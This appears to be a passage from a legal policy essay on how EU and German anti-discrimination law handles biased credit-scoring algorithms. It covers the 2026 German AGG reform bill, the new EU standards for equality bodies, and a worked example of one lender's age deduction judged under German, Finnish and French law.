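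The German Greens want a twelve-month limit for claims, starting only when the victim knows of the disadvantage and the facts behind her claim (Tesfaiesus, Slawik and colleagues, 2026, in *Gleiche Rechte für alle*). For algorithmic decisions, the starting point matters more than the extra months. If the twelve months began with the refusal letter, someone who learned from a newspaper two years later that her bank's model was biased would have already missed the deadline.

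### The German reform bill

Parliament held the first reading of the bill on 11 June 2026 (Hausding 2026, *Erste Lesung zur Novelle des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes*) and sent it to the legal affairs committee, which held a public hearing on 5 October (von Stosch 2026, *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*). The bill had not become law by mid-November.

Besides the longer time limit and the change for sex discrimination, the bill would give Germany's equality body, the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, a conciliation office. A rejected borrower could apply free of charge. The conciliator would try to reach an agreement and, if that failed, issue a non-binding proposal with findings of fact and a legal assessment. The AGG's shared burden of proof would apply. If the office forwarded her application to the bank in time, the borrower would also meet the deadline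 for her claim.

The conciliator could ask the bank for documents and further information, but the bill provides no penalty for a bank that refuses. The agency expects about 480 applications a year and thinks it would reject around 40 per cent for formal reasons, leaving fewer than 300 for the whole country. It plans three conciliator posts and one office post.

The agency's staff could also speak for a claimant in court if she agreed, but the agency could not file a case or be a party to one. It budgets for this support in about 50 cases a year, plus about four legal opinions at the request of a court. Stein (2026), in *Diskriminierungsschutz im Arbeitsverhältnis ist eine Machtfrage*, objects that the AGG would continue to rely entirely on individual lawsuits. Stein is writing about employees, who often fear retaliation if they sue. A borrower has less to fear from her bank, but the €680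 example shows that she also has less to gain from suing. The case for collective lawsuits is therefore at least as strong in lending.

Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) mostly covers private employers and companies, so it would not help someone whom a welfare office's model flags for a fraud check. The federal government considers existing protection against public authorities sufficient, partly because administrative courts have to investigate the facts themselves. The Greens reply that people who seek damages from the state usually bear the full burden of proof and have to show fault. Both points are right, but they concern different claims. An administrative court reviewing a benefit decision can demand the risk model from the authority, while a civil court in a damages case normally relies on the claimant to produce evidence.

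Some German states have filled part of this gap with their own statutes on discrimination by public authorities. Berlin was the first, followed by Rhineland-Palatinate in February 2026 and North Rhine-Westphalia in October. In *Lieber den Spatz in der Hand?*, Liebscher and Stöckle (2026) welcome the two new laws but consider them weaker than Berlin's in scope and enforcement. People flagged by the same software may therefore have different remedies in Cologne than in Munich.

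### Should the AGG mention algorithms?

The reform bill contains no rule on algorithms. Lorch and Streitbörger criticise this omission in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (2026) and describe a delivery service that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its face-recognition check did not recognise him. The Social Democrats' parliamentary group, which belongs to the governing coalition, welcomed the bill in *Wir stärken den Diskriminierungsschutz* (SPD-Fraktion, 2026), but said that it pays too little attention to discriminatory AI and promised to seek improvements.

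The omission does not make algorithmic discrimination lawful. Tesfaiesus and colleagues accept that the AGG's definition of indirect discrimination already covers automated systems, and they want parliament to say so expressly. Such a clause might persuade a cautious lawyer that the law applies, or alert a bank's developers to it, but it would not give a claimant any evidence. Mentioning algorithms only in the definition of indirect discrimination could even do some harm if a court inferred from this that software cannot discriminate directly.

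Other parts of the Greens' motion would change more:

- Companies would have to assess, document and audit systems that make or largely prepare decisions about individuals.
- Affected people, the agency and qualified associations could ask which data and factors a system used and what risks of discrimination it posed.
- The AGG would state that statistics and test applications can be enough to shift the burden of proof.
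- The agency and associations could ask a court to establish a breach without relying on one victim's rights.

The right to information is probably the most useful of these for a refused borrower. It would cover the system's risks as well as her own data. That could include group figures, which would let her find a disparity that an explanation of her own score cannot show. It would also largely close the gap that *Meister* left. Lenders can object that the AI Act will require much of the same documentation from December 2027, and that a second set of duties would cost money without adding much. This objection is fair for audits but much weaker for disclosure, since the AI Act gives applicants no access to approval rates by group.

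Lawsuits by associations would help with the other problem, the small sums at stake. An association would still need figures, so the two proposals work much better together. In November, the government's bill contained neither proposal.

### New EU standards for equality bodies

Two directives from 2024 are meant to reduce the differences between equality bodies. *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* sets standards for equality bodies on discrimination based on ethnic origin, the grounds in the employment directive, and sex in social security and in goods and services. Directive 2024/1500 sets the same standards for sex discrimination in employment and self-employment. Member states had to transpose both by 19 June 2026. Germany missed that deadline for the parts that depend on its bill.

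According to the preamble to Directive 2024/1499, earlier directives gave member states so much discretion that their equality bodies differ in mandate, powers, structure and funding, and protection against discrimination therefore differs from state to state. Some states had no body for workplace discrimination based on age, disability, religion or sexual orientation, because the employment directive did not require one.

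Under the new rules, equality bodies must not take instructions from the government or anyone else, and must be able to manage their own money and staff. They may still belong to a ministry if there are enough safeguards. Each state must give its body the people, technology and funds to carry out all its tasks effectively. According to the preamble, these resources should enable a body to assess whether automated systems, including AI, comply with non-discrimination rules. But the rules set no minimum budget, so a finance ministry can claim that the current one is adequate.

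The power to investigate is the most important change for algorithmic cases. If a woman complains that a lender's model disadvantages women, her equality body must have effective rights to obtain the information needed to establish whether it does. The body could ask for approval rates, the model's inputs and the cut-off for approval. It then gives a reasoned conclusion, and each member state chooses whether this is a binding decision or a non-binding opinion. The body must also be able to submit observations to a court and to do at least one of the following: sue on behalf of victims, join their lawsuits in support, or sue in its own name.

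This could solve the applicant's problem of proof because, according to the preamble, equality bodies will be able to establish facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. Someone in Galina Meister's position would no longer have to persuade the company to hand over its files, because a public body could obtain them. But she should go to that body before going to court, since states may forbid an inquiry once a lawsuit on the same case is pending.

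It is doubtful whether the German bill meets these standards. It assigns investigations to the conciliation office, which acts only when a victim applies and can only request documents from a private company. This does not look like an effective right of access. The directive's preamble also envisages inquiries on a body's own initiative, which matter most when victims do not know about the model. The bill allows the agency to give courts its opinion only when they ask, whereas the directive refers to a right to submit observations. The government can point out that the directive leaves the details to national law and practice. It can also argue that supporting a claimant at a hearing is one of the three permitted forms of litigation, and on litigation it is probably right.

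The Deutscher Frauenrat, an umbrella organisation of women's groups, accepts in its *Stellungnahme Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026) that the bill carries out EU requirements, but complains that the agency still lacks powers against structural discrimination. For example, the agency could not by itself pursue a case against a scoring model that disadvantages thousands of people.

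EU law itself limits the new standards for equality bodies to matters within the existing equality directives, without widening those directives. A state could therefore comply in full and still give its equality body no power over age discrimination in lending. The Consumer Credit Directive prohibits such discrimination, but each state decides who enforces it.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

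The German agency received 11,405 requests for advice in 2024, of which 4,807 concerned a ground and an area of life that the AGG covers. *Germany's Anti-Discrimination Reform* (2026) reports 13,067 requests for 2025, an increase of 15 per cent. These figures are not comparable with the number of judgments the Dutch institute issues or cases the Belgian body takes to court, because a request for advice may take one email while a judgment may take a year.

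A high number of complaints may also reflect public awareness of the equality body, so one country can record more complaints than another even if its banks discriminate less. In an EU survey cited in Directive 2024/1499, 71 per cent of respondents from ethnic minority or immigrant groups knew of no organisation that supports victims of discrimination.

Budgets per inhabitant are a somewhat better measure. The Greens want to raise the German agency's budget to at least €0.60 per person, which they describe as the European average. For about 83 million people, that would be roughly €50 million a year. The reform bill would add about €927,000 a year, or little more than one cent per person. Even per-person budgets are not fully comparable, because a body that runs a tribunal or covers human rights in general has higher costs than one that only gives advice.

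*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1196*, adopted on 5 June 2026, should eventually produce better figures. It sets out 24 common indicators, and a second regulation repeats them for Directive 2024/1500. States will report each body's powers, budget and number of employees, with separate counts of complaints, inquiries, decisions and court cases. The bodies will also say whether they can obtain the documents they need. That answer may reveal more than the list of formal powers, since companies may ignore a body's right to information.

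Member states must submit the first data by 19 June 2031, and then every five years. The data will leave out some of the cases that matter most for credit scoring, because states are to report only on matters within the EU directives, or an approximation of them. In the Svea Ekonomi case, the discrimination based on sex would count, but the discrimination based on age and place of residence would not. The directive does not allow the indicators to be used to rank member states.

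### The Council of Europe's guide

An equality body with strong powers can still fail if none of its staff know what to ask a lender for. In 2026 the Council of Europe published a guide for equality bodies on algorithmic discrimination. It draws on a project that focused on public administrations' use of AI and involved equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal.

The three countries started this work with different experience. Finland had already dealt with a scoring system in the Svea Ekonomi case, but that system awarded points for a few known characteristics. A learned model with hundreds of inputs has no such list of points, so an investigator would have to ask for test results.

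Belgium's equality bodies can go to court themselves, but they cover different grounds of discrimination. Unia deals with ethnic origin, disability, age and most others, and a separate institute deals with sex. If a model disadvantages mainly women of one ethnic origin, neither body sees the whole problem by looking only at its own ground. They would have to jointly request figures broken down by both characteristics.

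Since 2023, Portugal's Labour Code has stated that the rules on equal access to work also apply to decisions based on algorithms or other AI systems. This is close to the clarification that the German Greens want. A rejected candidate does not have to argue that the law covers software, but she still has to find out what the software did. The clause does not cover loans.

Guidance written for public administrations will need some adapting for banks, which owe outsiders much less information. An equality body can obtain some of this information under Article 77 of the AI Act if its country has listed it among the bodies with access. The Greens want German law to name the country's anti-discrimination agency as one of these bodies. A small equality body could also borrow expertise from other public bodies, since Directive 2024/1499 requires states to enable such cooperation. The directive's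 preamble mentions data protection authorities, which may already employ people who know how to examine a model.

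## One scoring model in several member states, and proposals for common rules

Suppose an online lender based in Lithuania uses a single scoring model in Germany, Finland and France. Three women aged 68, one in each country, apply for €8,000 to replace a car. They have the same pension, the same rent and no missed payments. An applicant needs 60 points, and each woman's finances earn her 66. But the model deducts 10 points from everyone over 65, because 5 per cent of older borrowers in the lender's data defaulted, compared with 4 per cent of younger ones. This leaves each woman with 56 points, so the lender refuses all three.

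### The same refusal in three countries

When a foreign business targets consumers in the country where they live, EU rules on cross-border disputes generally give them the protection of that country's law. This should also hold when a lender refuses a loan. German, Finnish and French law would therefore probably apply to the three refusals, even though one team in Vilnius built the model.

Each woman asks for an explanation and learns about the deduction. That settles most of the facts, because the model treats her worse than a younger applicant with the same finances. The parties can still dispute whether the law covers the loan and whether the lender can justify using age.

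| | Germany | Finland | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | The rules that transpose Article 6 of the Consumer Credit Directive; the General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) if the loan is "mass business" | The general equality statute and the rules that transpose Article 6 | The general equality statute and the rules that transpose Article 6 |
| **Who can act** | The applicant; the equality body can only advise her and seek a settlement | The applicant, the ombudsman or an association before the tribunal; the applicant in court | The applicant or an association; the Défenseur des droits can investigate |
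| **What she must show** | That age lowered her score and, under the AGG, that the loan is mass business | That age lowered her score | That age lowered her score |
| **The lender's defence** | An objective reason | An acceptable aim and proportionate means | A legitimate aim and necessary, appropriate means |
| **Remedy** | Damages, compensation for non-financial harm, an order to stop | A prohibition from the tribunal, compensation from a court | Damages from a court, a recommendation from the Défenseur des droits |
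| **Time limit** | Two months under the AGG | Two years for compensation | Usually five years |

The German applicant has the most legal points to argue. She would have to persuade the court that her automated loan is mass business, or that the "objective criteria" in Article 6 do not include statistics about age. The AGG's time limit may also run out before the lender explains her score.

The Finnish applicant can leave most of the work to the ombudsman. In the Svea Ekonomi case, the tribunal did not accept statistics about other people in place of the applicant's own finances, so a difference of one percentage point in default rates would probably not be an adequate defence for this lender. A prohibition would also protect later applicants in Finland.

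In France, a criminal case is more plausible than with most models because the developers deliberately included age in the model. But the lender would reply that it only meant to predict default.

On the same evidence, the Finnish applicant would probably win, the French applicant would have a good chance, and the German applicant's case would depend on two unsettled points of law, though none of them can count on getting the loan itself.

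### Changing the ground and the product

Suppose instead that the three women belong to an ethnic minority and that the model deducts the 10 points for a short credit history, which is more common in their group. Directive 2000/43 requires protection in all three countries. The German mass-business condition no longer applies, and each court must apply the same definition of indirect discrimination.

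In practice, all three applicants are probably worse off, because ethnic discrimination, the ground on which EU law is most uniform, is also the hardest to prove. The explanation of the score was enough to show age discrimination, but to show ethnic discrimination they need approval rates by ethnic group, and the lender has no record of its customers' origin. The Finnish ombudsman can at least investigate on the applicant's behalf, which the German agency cannot.

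Suppose the original 68-year-olds want a €150,000 mortgage over 20 years. The Consumer Credit Directive no longer applies, and the Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014, which regulates how lenders assess home buyers, has no equivalent of Article 6. This matters little in Finland and France, where the equality statutes cover services in general. In Germany, only the AGG still applies, and an individually negotiated mortgage is less likely to count as mass business. If it does not, the German applicant probably has no age discrimination claim.

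The lender's defence also becomes stronger in all three countries, because the loan would run until the borrower is 88. But the lender would still have to explain why her pension and the value of the house are not enough security.

Directive 2000/43 would still apply to a mortgage refused or overpriced because of ethnic origin, at least on the better view that lending is a service available to the public. An American study shows what good evidence might look like, though European claimants will rarely be able to compare borrowers so directly. Langenbucher (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services*, describes research on mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guaranteed against default. The guarantee fee depended only on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Borrowers with the same figures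 should therefore have paid the same interest, but Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more when they bought a home. On €150,000 that is about €120 in the first year. The difference is small, but lenders could not attribute it to default risk, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac carried that risk.

### Why the answers differ

The incoherence arises partly because the EU legislated for some grounds of discrimination in some sectors and left the rest to the member states. The model makes the same deduction from the German applicant's score whether she applies for a car loan or a home loan, but an EU rule on age covers only the car loan.

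The division of responsibility between authorities adds to the problem. The Lithuanian data protection authority would normally lead a GDPR investigation of this lender, and the Lithuanian financial supervisor would probably enforce the AI Act against it, but the equality bodies that hear from the three women are in Berlin, Helsinki and Paris. Institutions that Xenidis consulted expect significant difficulties in working together even within one country. Cooperation is unlikely to be easier when an equality body in Helsinki needs documents from a supervisor in Vilnius.

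The rules on data may also allow a company under suspicion to run a test that the equality body investigating it cannot. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the provider of this model to examine its data for bias. Article 4a lets providers and deployers use ethnic data for such tests, despite the GDPR's restrictions. Xenidis doubted that equality bodies could rely on the old wording of this permission, and the new wording does not name them either.

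Xenidis also identifies a conflict between two methods of making EU law. The equality directives set minimum protections that member states can exceed, whereas the AI Act is meant to let a company sell its system throughout the Union by meeting one set of requirements. Suppose the technical standards require bias tests only for the six grounds in the equality directives. The Lithuanian lender could meet them without testing for bias by place of residence, which French law protects, or language, which Finnish law protects, though it would still be liable under those laws.

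Remedies may also apply in only one country. If the Finnish tribunal prohibits the deduction for age, the lender can remove it for Finnish applicants and keep it for everyone else, which may take only a few hours of programming. Consumer associations could close part of this gap, because an EU directive from 2020 lets them bring representative actions, including cross-border ones, for breaches of consumer credit law. Such actions would help with the car loans, provided that Article 6 covers the deduction.

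### Adopting the horizontal directive

The proposed horizontal directive would deal most directly with the German mortgage. Germany would have to prohibit age discrimination in services generally, and the applicant would no longer have to show that her loan was mass business. She would also benefit from a shared burden of proof.

Ministers have made an economic case for equality. The Brussels Times' *EU links equality measures to higher job growth, warns against AI risks* (2026) reports that ministers called on the Commission and national governments to strengthen anti-discrimination measures in Council conclusions adopted on 19 October. It puts the cost of racial discrimination in the EU at €12.7 billion a year. That figure is a poor argument for this directive because EU law already prohibits racial discrimination in services. If racial discrimination still costs that much, money might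 be better spent on enforcing existing law.

The obvious obstacle is the need for unanimity. The 2008 text also lets states permit some uses of age in financial services, so Germany could permit the 10-point deduction and Finland could forbid it. The three women might therefore still get different answers after the directive took effect.

### More rules for particular sectors

The EU could instead copy Article 6 of the Consumer Credit Directive into the Mortgage Credit Directive. Both directives are internal market law, so no single government could block the change.

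Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the general argument for this approach. No single statute regulated the industrial revolution, and countries passed separate laws on matters such as workplace safety and pollution. Algorithmic decisions also raise different problems in different fields, so a legislature should ask which rules already apply in each field and why, what risks algorithms add, and whether those risks undermine the purpose of the rules.

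Existing mortgage rules aim to prevent irresponsible lending and keep the financial system stable. A crude deduction for age serves those aims badly if it excludes people who can easily repay, and it can prevent them from buying a home. A ban with an exception for justified differences would not undermine those aims. The same questions could have a different answer in insurance, where customers share risks. A very precise insurance model can make cover unaffordable for people in poor neighbourhoods even if every prediction is right.

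This approach leaves gaps between sectors. After mortgages, the legislature would have to consider phone contracts, business loans and tenant screening. It could easily repeat the vague wording of Article 6 each time and end up with five different tests for the same kind of model. Still, a mortgage rule is the smallest change that would give the German applicant a claim, and it needs far less agreement than the horizontal directive.

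### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission's newest consumer proposal does less for these applicants than its title suggests. The European Commission's *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age* (2026), published on 11 November, says the proposal aims for the same level of protection online as offline. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation and add nearly twenty obligations for digital services.

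Article 13 of the proposal, on personalised prices, would prohibit a trader from using profiling to set prices in a way likely to cause harm if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. It would not help the three women, since the lender refused them altogether. Even a lender that charged older people more would probably not breach it. Age is one factor in the proposal's general test of vulnerability, but a 68-year-old with a good pension is hardly vulnerable because of age alone, and traders would not have to collect extra data to find out whether a consumer is vulnerable. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough against personalised prices.

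The proposed enforcement powers are more relevant to equality law. The Commission could itself investigate infringements widespread across the Union and fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A single decision could then cover Germany, Finland and France. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that the Commission can enforce only directly applicable rules, which is a major reason for replacing the directive with a regulation. The equality directives would also have to be replaced with regulations first, which again requires unanimity under Article 19 TFEU. The proposal also keeps the existing exceptions for financial services, so national differences in lending would probably persist.

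### Common rules on proof

The applicants who challenged the deduction for a short credit history already had a right to equal treatment but lacked evidence. Applicants for jobs, flats and benefits have much the same difficulty. Xenidis cites one cause, which Milano and Prunkl call "epistemic fragmentation", in which algorithmic systems isolate people who would otherwise compare their experiences. People refused by a lender's website, for example, have probably never met, unlike workers in one office, who can talk about their pay.

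Xenidis therefore wants to ease the burden of proof further, and to give equality bodies strong rights to information even when a human makes the final decision with a model's help. The proposed AI liability directive contained a modest version of the first idea, which would have made some facts easier to presume, but the Commission withdrew it.

Zuiderveen Borgesius objects to general rules on algorithms because algorithms have such varied uses. A chess computer and a credit score do not carry the same risks. This objection is convincing for rules on which decisions are acceptable, but much less so for rules on evidence. A duty to disclose approval rates by sex and age to a court could work much the same way for a lender and an employer. Zuiderveen Borgesius also suggests that the law could require systems to be auditable when they help decide who gets insurance, credit or a job.

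The scope of such a duty is a harder problem. If it covered only algorithms, a bank could avoid it by returning to loan officers, who may be just as biased and are harder to test. It would be better to require the figures from anyone who decides on large numbers of applications, by whatever method. For ethnic origin, the duty would still have to be combined with voluntary samples or another lawful way to estimate a disparity.

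### Supervising the quality of the model

Langenbucher argues that the debate on credit scoring should move from anti-discrimination law to financial regulation, because both American and European equality law have fundamental difficulty dealing with algorithms. Langenbucher's agenda covers quality control at the lender, borrowers' rights to correct wrong data and to learn why they were refused credit, and personalised prices.

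Supervision has an advantage for people whom a model misjudges, because a supervisor can examine the model before a lender uses it to refuse anyone, and nobody has to find a protected ground or a comparison group. Lenders have some reason to cooperate, since they lose business when they refuse reliable borrowers. Supervision might also preserve the benefits of newer models. Langenbucher reports that an American regulator found that the online lender Upstart approved people with low credit scores about twice as often as a hypothetical traditional lender would have. But a campaign group tested Upstart with invented applicants who had the same job and income, and found that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black college, would have paid more than a graduate of New York University. A supervisor could ask whether the choice of college predicted default or merely reproduced old patterns.

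However, a high-quality model can still treat borrowers unequally. If borrowers over 65 do default slightly more often, the deduction for age makes the Lithuanian model more accurate, and a supervisor who cares only about accuracy would approve it. Langenbucher also points out that supervisors would have to express a violation of fundamental rights as a measurable benchmark, which requires them to balance the borrower's rights against others. Supervisors could therefore use financial regulation to catch many bad models, but they would need equality law to decide which accurate ones are unacceptable.

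### Leaving the differences in place

Some variety between national laws is worth keeping. If EU law had set a maximum level of protection, the Finnish tribunal might not have been able to prohibit Svea Ekonomi's use of age and place of residence. A country can also try out a broad list of grounds or a tribunal with binding powers before others adopt it. Xenidis argues that the AI Act must not weaken these stronger national laws and that nobody should treat them as obstacles to trade.

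This is a good reason for common rules to set a minimum, but a poor reason to have no common rules on age in mortgage lending. Member states with strong systems can lead only if others follow, and Germany has been slow to do so. More than eight years after the Finnish decision of 2018, the AGG still has its mass-business limit for age, and the reform bill would keep it.
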